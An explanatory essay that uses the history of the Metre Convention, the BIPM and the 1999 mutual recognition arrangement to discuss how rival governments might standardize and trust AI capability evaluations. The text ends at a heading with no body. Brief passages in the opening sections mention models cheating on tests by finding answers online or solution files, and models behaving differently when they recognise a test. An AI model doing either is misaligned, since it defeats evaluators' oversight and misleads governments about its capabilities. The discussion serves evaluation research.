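# What the history of international measurement treaties teaches about standardizing AI capability evaluations

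## What measuring an AI capability involves, and the basic terms of metrology

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Through treaties and shared institutions, states have agreed to accept a kilogram certified in one country as a kilogram in another, even when the two governments distrust each other. Governments now have a related problem with artificial intelligence. Several run capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, and they care most about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks.

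Suppose two governments test the same model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. One reports that the model solved 62% of its tasks, and the other reports 41%. They may have unknowingly tested different versions of the model, one set of tasks may have been harder, or one team may have been better at getting the model to perform well. Nobody can tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right, and if the governments are rivals, each will also wonder whether the other deliberately altered its figure.

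### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluator who asks a model many questions and counts the right answers must make many choices along the way, most of which can change the score. Together, these choices are called the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discusses many of them in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has run joint tests of AI models since 2024. Its guide is for automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers.

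An evaluator first decides which ability to test. "Cyberattack ability" is too vague, because it could mean spotting a flaw in source code, writing a program that exploits the flaw, or moving from one compromised machine to the rest of a company's network. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another. The Network asks evaluators to write a precise definition in advance, state what it leaves out, and measure sub-skills separately. Two governments that skip this step may measure different abilities under the same name, so their results could differ by any amount.

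Evaluators next choose the tasks, which many take from an existing collection, or benchmark. If every strong model solves nearly all the tasks, the score no longer separates the models. If a model was trained on the tasks, its score will probably be higher than it would be on new ones. Keeping the tasks private reduces that risk but also prevents foreign governments from inspecting them. Evaluators who want to automate their tests also tend to choose tasks that a machine can grade, which may not be the tasks they most want to know about.

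Then the evaluator has to get the model to show what it can do. The prompts, tools, computing budget and other help used for this are called elicitation. A clumsy instruction can make a capable model misread the task. More "reasoning effort", or intermediate working before the answer, generally raises both the score and the cost. If the developer's safeguards are on, the model may refuse a hacking task it could have solved, and the refusal counts as a failure. The choice of hosting company can also affect the result, since one host may round off the model's parameters to save money, or let it read less text at a time than another host would. For agents, which use tools and act over many steps, evaluators also have to choose the software that manages the model's calls and the sealed environment in which it works. The Network leaves most of that to other guidance.

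An evaluator who keeps tuning the prompts to raise the score on the test tasks will end up with prompts that fit those tasks and little else. The Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into a handful for first experiments, a larger set for tuning, and a set that the evaluator leaves untouched until the final run. Its rule of thumb is 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final run.

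A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each task and how those attempts are counted. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any given task on each attempt, and it makes five independent attempts at every task. If the evaluator reports the average over all attempts, the expected score is 20%. If one success in five is enough (a rule known as pass@5), the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the rule requires at least three successes in five, it is about 6%. The model behaves identically in all three cases. The 67% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry freely, while the 6% figure is more relevant to a company that wants dependable help. No rule is neutral, so the two governments could not be expected to choose the same one independently.

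The last step is grading. If a task has a checkable answer, such as a code hidden on the target machine, a short program can grade it. For open-ended work, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, with a written marking scheme, and the Network wants them to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. A lenient judge raises every score. A model can also raise its own score by cheating, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators catch this by reading the transcripts or scanning them with software.

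In the Network's view, two laboratories should always use the same grading. The choice is harder for prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can suit another badly, and a bad prompt reveals little about what the model could have done. Using identical prompts makes the laboratories' scores easier to compare but may miss a model's best performance. If each laboratory tunes its own prompts, both may get nearer to that performance, but part of the gap between their scores then reflects the skill of the testers.

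### Measurand, calibration, uncertainty and traceability

Metrologists have standard terms for the parts of this problem, defined in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which a joint committee of eight international organizations publishes. The definitions here come from the third edition, JCGM (2012).

A measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured", so it can differ from the quantity people actually measure. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but the room is at 23 °C, the rod will be slightly longer than it would be at 20 °C, and someone has to correct the measurement. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary, concludes that analysts must work out what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication. The Network asks much the same of AI evaluators.

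Measuring a quantity can change it, so that the measured value differs from the one intended. For example, a voltmeter can draw enough current to lower the voltage of the battery under test. An engineer can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the battery and voltmeter. Similarly, an AI model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Nobody has a comparable correction for a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, and the Network treats the size of that effect as an open research question.

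A grocer's scale can illustrate the other terms. Suppose a technician puts a 1,000 g standard weight on the scale and the display reads 1,002 g. The first step of calibration is this comparison, which relates the scale's reading to the value of the standard. The second step uses that relation to convert later readings into results, here by subtracting 2 g from readings near a kilogram. Calibration in this sense does not mean adjusting the scale, which could keep reading 2 g high for years without harm as long as everyone applied the correction.

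The technician's weight needs calibration too, against a better standard, and that standard against one at the national metrology institute, the laboratory that maintains a country's measurement standards (NIST in the United States, NIM in China). The institute's own standard is traced to the international reference, which for mass is the definition of the kilogram as laboratories put it into practice. The BIPM, the bureau near Paris created by the Metre Convention of 1875, helps the national institutes compare their standards. The OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, writes model rules for instruments regulated by law, such as grocers' scales.

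A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations like this one connects it to a reference, with an uncertainty at every link. NIST maintains the national reference standards, and other organizations are responsible for tracing their own results to them. JCGM notes that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake. For example, a scale that is accurate to within 50 g can give traceable results but is useless for weighing saffron.

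Uncertainty is easy to confuse with error. *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement* (Bell, 1999) defines error as the difference between the measured value and the true value, and uncertainty as a figure for the doubt about the result. The scale's 2 g is a known error, and subtracting it corrects the reading. There is still doubt about how accurately the technician's weight is known and how much the scale's readings scatter. Metrologists express each doubt as a standard uncertainty, stated as one standard deviation. They calculate some of these figures from the statistics of repeated readings and get others from sources such as a calibration certificate or experience with similar instruments.

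If the sources of doubt are independent and simply add to the result, the rule for combining them is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$u_c = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

If the technician's weight contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.3 g and the scale's scatter and rounding contribute 0.4 g, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 g. According to NIST, when the possible values follow a bell curve, an interval of one standard uncertainty either side of the result covers the true value with about 68% confidence. That is too little for most practical purposes, so laboratories usually double the standard uncertainty. This gives an expanded uncertainty of 1 g, with a coverage of about 95%. If the scale reads 1,002 g for a bag of apples, the bag weighs 1,000 g, give or take 1 g.

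Squaring makes the largest component dominate. If the national institute's calibration, further up the chain, contributes an uncertainty of 0.01 g, the combined uncertainty rises from 0.5 g to 0.5001 g. Uncertainty grows with every link, but if the upper links are accurate enough, they add very little to the uncertainty of a grocer's scale at the bottom of a long chain.

The same arithmetic applies to the two governments. JCGM calls two results for one measurand compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. Let each government have used 100 tasks, drawn separately and at random from one large pool, with one attempt per task. The luck of the draw then gives each score a standard uncertainty of about 4.9 percentage points, and the difference between them one of about 6.9. Twice that is 14 points. The gap is 21, so chance in the choice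 of tasks is a poor explanation. (Had both used the same 100 tasks, their results would probably have risen and fallen together, and the gap would look stranger still.)

When results are incompatible, either someone measured wrongly, which includes understating the uncertainty, or the quantity changed between the measurements. In the AI case, understated uncertainty seems the likely explanation. The 4.9 points don't account for the wording of the prompts, the reasoning effort, the hosting company or the leniency of the judge. A metrologist would expect an uncertainty budget, which lists every component of the uncertainty, its size and how it entered the total. An error bar that reflects only the number of tasks covers just one component. The incompatibility also doesn't show which government's result to doubt. Bell, writing about carpentry, notes that when two measurements disagree you may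 not know which is wrong, but a third that agrees with one of them at least gives you reason to suspect the other.

Metrologists still disagree about these terms. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty, without mathematics, as the doubt that remains about the measurand's value after a measurement. Of the about 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, though half also wanted more justification. The committee then agreed to put a draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition to a vote, and that draft kept the old definition. Another of the committee's working groups held a workshop on AI in November 2025, after which it wanted, among other things, a terminology that metrologists and AI researchers could share.

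### Comparable, valid and credible

In disputes over AI evaluations, people tend to conflate three questions: whether two results are comparable, whether they are valid, and whether a party that distrusts the tester has reason to believe them.

In metrology, two measurements are comparable if they trace back to the same reference, even if their values are very different. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is comparable with the distance from Paris to London because both trace back to the metre. AI evaluation has no such unit, but metrology's vocabulary also allows a measurement procedure to serve as the reference. An agreed evaluation protocol might therefore serve, though it would have to be strict. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and holds that any change to the procedure creates a new instrument. Its example is a set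 of 353 word pairs, with human ratings of how similar the words are, that researchers use to test software. The set came with no instructions on which statistic to compute, so users chose one by custom. By this standard, a laboratory that rewrites the prompts, or allows ten attempts where another allows five, has built a different instrument.

A test is valid if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists and AI evaluators call construct validity. Two laboratories could give the same model the same thousand multiple-choice questions about hacking, with the same settings, and get scores within a point of each other. Those scores would be comparable, but they would show what the model knows about hacking, which is only indirect evidence of whether it can break into a defended network. Physical measurement has a milder form of this problem. A method that works for nitrogen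 in water must be validated again before a laboratory uses it on human blood serum. Valid tests can also produce scores that aren't comparable. If two governments each built a realistic network and had the model attack it, both tests might be valid, but their scores would have no common reference.

An evaluation's credibility depends on who ran it and what others can check. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and every setting, and document which configurations they tried and discarded. A colleague who assumes good faith can learn a great deal from these records, but a rival government will notice that the tester produced all of them. The records could look complete even if the tester had run a weaker model than the one named, put little effort into elicitation to make a dangerous model look harmless, or left out the runs that went badly. Better statistics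 do little to resolve these doubts, because a standard uncertainty does not account for deliberate deception.

A customer who doubts a grocer's scale can weigh the apples on another one, but a government that doubts a rival's evaluation of an unreleased model usually cannot repeat the test, because it has no access to the model. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the government can repeat the test on an identical copy.

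## The Metre Convention of 1875 and the bureau it created

In the 1860s the metre was the length of a platinum bar that French scientists had made in 1799 to equal one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The bar was kept in the French national archives. Spain, the Netherlands, many Italian and German states and several South American republics had adopted the metric system by then, and all of them relied on copies. A foreign government that doubted its copy needed French permission to check it against the original, much as a government today needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model.

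The bar was awkward to copy. Its length was the distance between its end faces, so comparing it with a copy usually meant touching them, and inspectors in the 1860s found them worn. In 1863 a Prussian and French commission compared Prussia's platinum copy with the original and found it about three thousandths of a millimetre too long. The North German Confederation's metric law of 1868 made this copy the legal standard and gave its length as 1.00000301 metres. The error was too small to matter to a cloth merchant, but German law now depended on a measurement that nobody could repeat without going back to the French archives.

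Surveyors had more reason to worry than merchants. They measured one baseline on the ground with metal rods and calculated other distances from the angles of a network of triangles covering the country, so any error in the rods carried over to every distance on the map. If the rods of two neighbouring countries disagreed by ten parts in a million, an arc of 1,000 kilometres would come out ten metres longer in one survey than in the other. In the 1860s Johann Jacob Baeyer, a retired Prussian general, organised an association to join the surveys of central Europe and work out the shape of the Earth. In 1867 the association called for a new European metre, as close as possible to the one in Paris, and for an international bureau of weights and measures. Businessmen and statisticians at the Paris exhibition that year wanted the metric system adopted everywhere, for the sake of trade.

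French scientists were reluctant to make a new metre because France already had one, but if France refused, other countries might make one without it. In 1869 the government of Napoleon III invited foreign states to send scientists to an International Metre Commission in Paris.

### War, and a quarrel over a laboratory

France declared war on Prussia in July 1870, three weeks before the commission was due to meet. The meeting went ahead in August without the Germans, and the delegates who came postponed the main decisions. German scientists attended when the full commission met in September 1872, even though France had by then lost the war and, with it, Alsace and part of Lorraine.

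The commission decided to copy the old bar as it stood. Newer surveys had shown that the bar was slightly shorter than one ten-millionth of the distance from pole to equator, but better surveys would no doubt have changed the figure again, and a stable, shared reference was more useful than a correct one. For the new bars, the commission chose an alloy of platinum with 10% iridium. Fine engraved lines would mark the length, so that observers could compare the bars through microscopes without touching the ends. The commission also recommended that member states jointly fund a bureau in Paris.

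Delegates of twenty states met in Paris on 1 March 1875 to negotiate a treaty. They largely agreed on the new prototypes but disagreed about what should happen once each state had its copies. Germany, Switzerland and others wanted a permanent laboratory under international control. Britain and the Netherlands preferred a vault that a commission would open whenever somebody needed a comparison.

Supporters of the laboratory argued that metal can change. If a national kilogram lost mass, its owner would find out only by weighing it against others, which takes trained staff, good balances and a room with a steady temperature. Surveyors also needed a place to calibrate their rods. Opponents replied that most of the work would end once the copies had gone out, and that a permanent staff would then look for something else to do. The staff did later take on other work, though few physicists have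 objected. Britain also objected because its own law did not require metric units and the government did not want to ask Parliament for money to promote them from abroad. Even in France, General Arthur Morin, whose Conservatoire des arts et métiers was in charge of making the new standards, opposed a permanent bureau.

The side that wanted a laboratory won but made concessions. Article 6 limited the bureau to a list of tasks, nearly all of them comparisons of standards, and Article 7 provided for a smaller staff after the prototypes were distributed. When the Belgian government presented the treaty to the lower house of its parliament, it described the bureau as "scientific, permanent and neutral", though only the first two adjectives appear in Article 1.

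Seventeen states signed the treaty on 20 May 1875. BIPM's *The Metre Convention* lists them as Germany, Argentina, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Brazil, Denmark, Spain, the United States, France, Italy, Peru, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Norway (then under one king), Switzerland, Turkey and Venezuela. Britain, the Netherlands and Greece attended but did not sign. Britain joined in 1884, the Netherlands in 1929 and Greece in 2001. The US Senate took three years to approve the treaty, according to the official American text, *Convention—Weights and Measures*.

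### Who controls the bureau

In Article 1 of BIPM's *Convention du Mètre et Règlement Annexe*, the parties agree to found and maintain the bureau at shared expense ("à frais communs"). The treaty placed two bodies above the bureau. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) consists of government delegates, with one vote per state. It elects the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which directs the bureau. The committee had fourteen members at first and has had eighteen since 1921, each from a different state.

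By custom, the committee's members are scientists who serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from their governments, but the separation is not complete. Under the treaty wording in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026), committee members are entitled to a seat at the conference and "may, at the same time, be delegates of their Governments". Many also run or have run national laboratories, which depend on those governments for money. Still, a government that wanted to distort a measurement would have to persuade a committee made up mostly of foreigners, all of whom had laboratories they could use to detect the distortion.

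France got the headquarters, and the president of the Paris Academy of Sciences chairs the conference. The French government provided the Pavillon de Breteuil, a former royal building outside Paris damaged in the war of 1870. But foreigners initially held the posts that mattered most for daily work. The committee's first president was a Spanish general and surveyor, Carlos Ibáñez, and no Frenchman directed the bureau until 1889.

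States paid in proportion to their population, which the original regulations multiplied by three if metric units were compulsory in the country, by two if they were optional and by one otherwise. The contribution scale has since changed, and the bureau remains cheap to run. Its budget for 2025 was about €14.7 million, according to CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026).

A state could leave after twelve years, with a year's notice, but it then gave up its ownership share in the bureau and the international prototypes. The prototypes went into a vault with three locks. The bureau's director held one key, the committee's president another and the head of the French archives the third, so neither the staff nor the host government could open the vault alone.

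### The prototypes of 1889

The prototypes were completed fourteen years after the treaty. The French had cast a large quantity of alloy in 1874, but the committee rejected it after chemists found iron and ruthenium in it. Johnson Matthey, a London firm, then made a purer alloy, although Britain had not yet joined the Convention when the work began.

The bureau's staff compared the finished bars and cylinders with one another and with the standards that would become the international prototypes. No two were exactly equal. In September 1889, the first General Conference approved the set on the basis that every national metre was within 0.01 millimetres of the international one and every national kilogram within one milligram. Each standard came with a certificate of its measured deviation. The American kilogram, number 20, was 0.039 milligrams light, and the Americans corrected for that when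 they used it.

The delegates then drew lots for the copies. Some copies were closer to their nominal values than others, and negotiating over them would have invited suspicion that France, or a country with friends at the bureau, had taken the best. The draw prevented this favouritism but not mistakes or fraud in the certificates. To guard against those, states relied on the published measurements and on their ability to compare the copies among themselves.

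The bureau also rechecked the national standards. It called in the kilograms around 1900, after the Second World War and between 1988 and 1992, and it remeasured metre bars between the wars. The kilograms had drifted apart, which is one reason the kilogram is no longer defined by a metal cylinder. Advocates of a depository had underestimated how much checking even inert platinum would need. Copies of an open-weight AI model do not drift apart in this way.

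### Yards, pounds and the Mendenhall Order

States could join without adopting metric units, as the United States did. Congress had made the metric system lawful in 1866 but not compulsory, and most Americans kept using yards and pounds. However, the government's standard yard was a bronze bar from Britain, and comparisons in London suggested that the bar's length had changed relative to the British original.

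On 5 April 1893 Thomas Corwin Mendenhall, who ran the US federal survey and its office of weights and measures, announced with the Treasury's approval that the office would treat the new metre and kilogram as its fundamental standards. From then on the yard was 3600/3937 of a metre, or about 0.914402 metres, and the pound was 1/2.20462 of a kilogram, though shoppers noticed no difference. In 1959 the United States, Britain and four Commonwealth countries agreed on a yard of exactly 0.9144 metres, which shortened the American yard by two parts in a million, or about three millimetres in a mile.

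A state could therefore accept the common reference and keep its own units, provided it fixed one ratio between them. This worked because a yard and a metre both measure length. Rival governments may not be able to keep their own AI benchmarks and publish a conversion in the same way, because two cyberattack benchmarks may measure different abilities. If one model does better on the first and another does better on the second, no ratio will convert the scores.

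The Convention also did not require members to accept each other's calibration certificates, and there was no general agreement to do so until 1999. States sent their standards to the bureau when they wanted a comparison, but the bureau had no right to inspect national laboratories for false weights.

### How far science stood above politics

BIPM's *About the Metre Convention* says the treaty "united nations under a shared vision". There is some truth in this. The 1875 conference coincided with a war scare that began in April, when a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight and other governments feared that Germany would attack France again. The French foreign minister, the Duc Decazes, was appealing to Britain and Russia for help while his ministry hosted the talks on the metre. France and Germany both signed the treaty within days of the scare passing in mid-May.

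But politics decided much, including who joined and when members could meet. The First World War stopped the committee's meetings, though its German president, Wilhelm Foerster, kept his post throughout. The General Conference, due by 1919, did not meet until 1921, when states extended the Convention beyond length and mass. Under the 1921 text, which FCDO's *International Convention Modifying the Convention signed at Paris on May 20, 1875* (1923) prints in French and English, the bureau also became responsible for physical constants and for coordinating similar work in other institutes. The revision allowed the bureau's work to expand to electrical units and later to most of modern physics.

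*International Convention for the Amendment* (1921) lists Germany, Austria and Hungary as parties to this revision, along with France, Britain and the United States. Elsewhere, German scientists were excluded. The International Research Council, which Allied academies had founded in 1919, barred Germany until 1926. A better explanation for the difference than goodwill among physicists is that the Metre Convention was a treaty between governments, and the victorious governments had chosen to list it in the Treaty of Versailles among the technical agreements that would continue to apply between them and Germany. Goodwill can't explain the difference, since many of the same countries were involved in both cases. Russia, an original signatory, was missing from the 1921 list, and the Soviet government took up its membership in 1925.

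The Second World War did more damage. No General Conference met between 1933 and 1948, although the regulations require one at least every six years. The committee had planned to change the electrical units on 1 January 1940, but the change took effect eight years late. The bureau kept operating in occupied France with a small staff, and the international prototypes survived.

The United States and the Soviet Union both remained members during the Cold War, and China joined in 1977. The 1960 conference named the International System of Units and replaced the metre bar with a wavelength of light, which any well-equipped laboratory could reproduce without relying on the bureau near Paris.

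The Metre Convention's subject helped it survive because it gave rival countries little to fight over. An inaccurate metre would not have helped any country win a war, and every country with railways, maps or exports lost something if its metre differed from its neighbours'. Delegates to the 1875 conference also did not have to reveal military secrets to share a platinum bar. A government that evaluates its own most capable AI model may have secrets to protect and a reason to distort the result, so the convention's survival is only modest evidence that a similar body for AI would survive the same strains.

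In March 2026 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) had an American vice-president and a Chinese member, and the officers who prepare its meetings had just discussed what it called "the current geopolitical situation". It had no Russian member, but most member states have no seat. Iran was paying off its arrears to avoid suspension on 1 January 2027. Peru, which signed the convention in 1875, had dropped to associate status and wanted to become a full member again. Unpaid dues were the committee's only known reason for threatening anyone with suspension or exclusion that spring.

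### The conference of October 2026

The General Conference met at Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026. Delegates could join the discussions online, but the CIPM had decided in June that states could vote only through delegates attending in person (CIPM, 2026).

One of the adopted resolutions concerns universal membership. CGPM's *On universal adherence to the Metre Convention* reports that the number of member states rose from 48 in 1999 to 64 by 2022, which still left out much of the world. The resolution's draft, in BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), sets out an observer status for states that use the international units and world time but take no part in the bureau's activities. Observers may watch the conference make decisions and attend some meetings and training. They pay nothing and have no right to the bureau's technical services. A hesitant government can therefore see how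 the system works, but it does not get its own measurements checked.

The conference also adopted a resolution on the "digital transformation" of metrology. The draft, which the committee had approved in January, mentions AI only briefly. It cites the rapid advance of AI as one reason for "timely and coordinated responses" to new technology and regulation. Under the draft, the committee would help develop "digital metrology for artificial intelligence (AI) and complex systems", including quality checks on large sensor networks, and national laboratories would work on "data and AI quality metrics". Most of the rest concerns machine-readable units and certificates. The draft contains no programme for testing what AI models can do and does not mention dangerous capabilities.

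Metrologists have shown more interest in AI outside the conference hall. The bureau's digital forum this year included talks on certifying AI systems and on testing AI in safety-critical applications (BIPM, *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026*, 2026). But BIPM's strategic plan (2026) includes AI among its priorities because it "opens new pathways for metrological traceability", which treats AI as a tool for metrologists rather than as something for them to measure.

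The long gap between meetings of the Convention's highest body is a problem for a subject that moves as fast as AI evaluation. The previous conference ended on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next was not due for four years. The field of testing chatbots and agents for dangerous abilities developed during that gap.

The conference can act faster when a deadline forces it to. World time, or UTC, follows atomic clocks, with an occasional leap second added to match the Earth's uneven rotation. In 2022 the conference decided to allow a larger gap between the two by 2035. In March 2025 a workshop of experts put the chance of needing a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%. This would mean removing a second from world time for the first time, and the estimated cost of preparing for it was similar to that of the millennium bug. Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre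 en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reported that the delegates at Versailles brought the change forward to 20 May 2027. The draft also warned that further delay might lead some users to adopt the time of a satellite navigation system instead. Similarly, if an official AI benchmark falls out of date, testing laboratories could switch to a more current one from a company or country.

Most technical work continues between conferences. The committee met in March and June 2026 and took another decision by correspondence in July, and specialist committees report to it on time, radiation and other fields. A body for AI evaluation could divide its work the same way, with governments settling membership and money every few years and a technical committee revising test protocols every few weeks. Large new projects are harder to start, because the conference has just passed its resolution on the bureau's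 funding for 2028 to 2031 and expects to meet next in 2030. Until then, a government that wants the bureau to take up AI evaluation would probably have to lend it staff or pay for a joint project, both of which the draft funding resolution encouraged members to do.

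## The 1999 arrangement by which national laboratories recognise each other's measurements

In the 1980s many American regulators would accept only measuring instruments that NIST, the US national institute, had calibrated. A foreign manufacturer had to send its instruments to the United States and wait, even if its own country had a good national laboratory. In principle this was unnecessary, since both countries used the same metre and kilogram, and NIST did not welcome the extra work.

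The regulators had reason to be cautious, because a shared definition of a unit doesn't show that a particular laboratory has put it into practice correctly. The bureau's comparisons had established that national metres and kilograms agreed, but industry also needed measurements of pressure and force. Laboratories derive these from the basic units with further equipment, so two laboratories with equally good kilograms can still build pressure standards with different faults.

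From the early 1980s the institutes of the main trading nations made bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing standards with it. NIST then explained the results to regulators, who could ignore them. The CIPM, the committee that directs the BIPM, first discussed these agreements in 1983, according to *The CIPM MRA* (Henson 2015), a history by a BIPM official. The committee was reluctant to intervene in what looked like a matter between pairs of states, but it could see that the agreements would multiply. Covering every pair among 38 countries would take 703 of them. Small countries also had too little trade to interest a large partner in the work.

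Two other groups wanted a common system. Accreditation bodies, which check the competence of commercial laboratories, spread quickly in Europe in the early 1990s. Their assessors could trace a laboratory's instruments to a national institute but could not easily tell whether that institute measured as well as it claimed, so they asked for a database. The national institutes had meanwhile formed regional organisations, which ran their own comparisons and needed a way to link these comparisons. At the same time, tariffs were falling and governments were paying more attention to the remaining technical obstacles to trade.

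The General Conference approved the arrangement's principles in 1995. The directors of the national institutes reviewed a draft line by line in 1997 and discussed the text in detail again in 1998. Many of them were not used to foreign colleagues reviewing their work, and some of their institutes had no formal quality system. On 14 October 1999, directors from 38 states and representatives of two international organizations signed the mutual recognition arrangement, known as the CIPM MRA.

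The CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) describes a technical arrangement among institute directors, not governments, though the directors sign with their authorities' approval. It creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law, and a signatory can leave on six months' notice. Each state has one signatory, which need not be a laboratory. *Metre Convention and CIPM MRA*, from the Euro-Asian regional organisation COOMET, lists Russia's standards agency as a signatory from the first day, and COOMET names the Ministry of Economy as Ukraine's signatory. Because the arrangement is not a treaty, no parliament had to ratify it, which probably saved years, but it also bound no regulator.

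### Running a comparison

The CIPM has ten specialist committees, most of which cover a field such as length, mass or chemistry. They choose the key comparisons, which test the main techniques in each field, and normally only the most competent laboratories take part. One participant, the pilot laboratory, organises each comparison under the rules in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021).

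Suppose the travelling standard is a gauge block, a small steel bar with flat, parallel ends nominally 100 mm apart. The pilot laboratory first checks that the block is stable and will survive transport. It then writes a protocol that defines the quantity to be measured, in this case the block's length at 20 °C, and gives instructions for unpacking, inspecting and handling the block. The protocol also lists the main components of uncertainty that every laboratory must evaluate, the timetable, the customs papers and who pays for damage.

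The protocol lets each laboratory choose how to put the metre into practice, because the purpose is to compare what laboratories achieve with their own equipment and methods. If they all used the same method, a shared mistake could go unnoticed. An AI comparison on this pattern would specify the model and the quantity to report but let each laboratory decide how to elicit the model's capabilities.

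The block can travel from one laboratory to the next, or return to the pilot between visits. The pilot measures it repeatedly, because a block that changed length in transit would make good laboratories appear to disagree. When a single standard circulates, normally no more than three institutes from each region take part, and the circulation should last at most eighteen months. Reports and approvals take longer. According to CCM's *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022), from the committee for mass, key comparisons usually take several years.

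Each laboratory has six weeks after its measurements to send the pilot its result and a complete uncertainty budget. The pilot excludes any result that comes without one. If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but does not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy, because a laboratory that knew it was 90 nanometres too high might find a reason to subtract that amount. The length committee's guidance, *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology and monitoring their impact* (Lewis and Eves, 2022), also forbids repeated corrections, so that no laboratory can guess its way to the right answer.

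The pilot then circulates a confidential first draft with every laboratory's name and result. From this point, a laboratory can withdraw a result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as damage to the travelling standard, and all the participants consent. Once the participants agree on the draft, it goes to the specialist committee for approval and is then published. A participant who disputes the results can take the matter to the CIPM.

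These rules are better at preventing other participants from adjusting their results than at preventing the pilot laboratory from adjusting its own, because the pilot usually takes part in the comparison and sees the other results as they arrive. Rival states would probably want the pilot to lodge its result with a third party before it receives the others.

### The reference value and the degrees of equivalence

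Nobody knows the block's true length, so the pilot calculates a reference value from the participants' results. One common method is a weighted mean, in which a laboratory counts for more if its standard uncertainty *u* is small:

$$x_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum x_i/u_i^2}{\sum 1/u_i^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{u_{\text{ref}}^2} = \sum \frac{1}{u_i^2}$$

A laboratory's degree of equivalence consists of its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

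$$D_i = x_i - x_{\text{ref}}, \qquad U(D_i) = 2\,u(D_i)$$

If the laboratory's result was included in the weighted mean, *u*(*D*ᵢ)² equals *u*ᵢ² − *u*ref². The variances are subtracted because the laboratory's result pulls the reference value towards itself, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. If the result was left out of the mean, the two variances are added.

Four imaginary laboratories measured the gauge block. The table gives their results in nanometres above 100 mm, first with all four included in the reference value and then with laboratory S left out of it.

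| Laboratory | Result | Standard uncertainty | *D* ± *U*, reference value 60 | *D* ± *U*, reference value 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | −20 ± 13 | −5 ± 12 |
| Q | 50 | 20 | −10 ± 37 | +5 ± 37 |
| R | 60 | 20 | 0 ± 37 | +15 ± 37 |
| S | 150 | 20 | +90 ± 37 | +105 ± 43 |

When all four are included, S is far from the reference value. P also appears to be wrong, although it states the smallest uncertainty and agrees well with Q and R. This is because S has pulled the reference value up by 15 nanometres. If S is excluded, the other three fit the new value.

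Metrologists disagree about when they may leave a result out. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes a comparison of natural gas mixtures among 14 institutes, in which the organisers took the weighted mean of the largest group of mutually consistent results. This method can give a wrong value because a majority can share an error. *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2* (Possolo, 2021) presents a task group's proposals for changing the rules. The group, whose members came from nine countries including the United States and Russia, thought that a laboratory should not be excluded merely for being an outlier, and that any exclusion should have a documented cause, such as a known fault in the equipment. It also recommended recalculating the reference value with each laboratory left out in turn, to show each one's influence.

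The same proposal would let organisers choose the statistical method after seeing the data, as long as they had agreed beforehand how to choose it. The 2021 rules put the method in the protocol. The task group had a good statistical argument, since a method that works well for consistent results may work badly for scattered ones. But if the participants were rivals, each would suspect the others of favouring whichever method made their own result look best, so a method fixed in advance would be easier to defend.

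The reference value is normally close to the value in international units, but an individual laboratory's result may be closer. In some comparisons, no reference value makes sense, so the report gives only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

For any pair, metrologists can calculate an agreement ratio, which they usually write as *E*ₙ. If the two results are independent, it is the difference between them divided by the combined expanded uncertainty:

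$$E_n = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}$$

Dividing the difference between two results by their combined expanded uncertainty gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 indicates disagreement. Laboratories P and Q have expanded uncertainties of 20 and 40 nanometres and their results differ by 10 nanometres, so their ratio is about 0.2. The results from laboratories R and S differ by 90 nanometres and have a ratio of 1.6. The two governments' AI scores of 62% and 41%, each from 100 tasks, have a ratio of 1.5.

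Even honest and competent laboratories will exceed 1 about one time in twenty, because the ranges cover only 95%. For measurements at many wavelengths, the photometry committee (CCPR) therefore tolerates up to one point in twenty outside the range if the misses look random. Salzenstein and colleagues report that in a comparison of microphone calibrations among seven institutes, about 94% of the results across all frequencies agreed with the reference values within their uncertainties. That is close to the share expected if the laboratories had judged their uncertainties well.

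A laboratory can lower its ratio by stating a larger uncertainty, without measuring better. If S had stated a standard uncertainty of 60 nanometres instead of 20, its ratio with R would have fallen to 0.7. But S could not then honestly offer customers the more accurate service, and the arrangement would make that limitation public.

### From a comparison to a published claim

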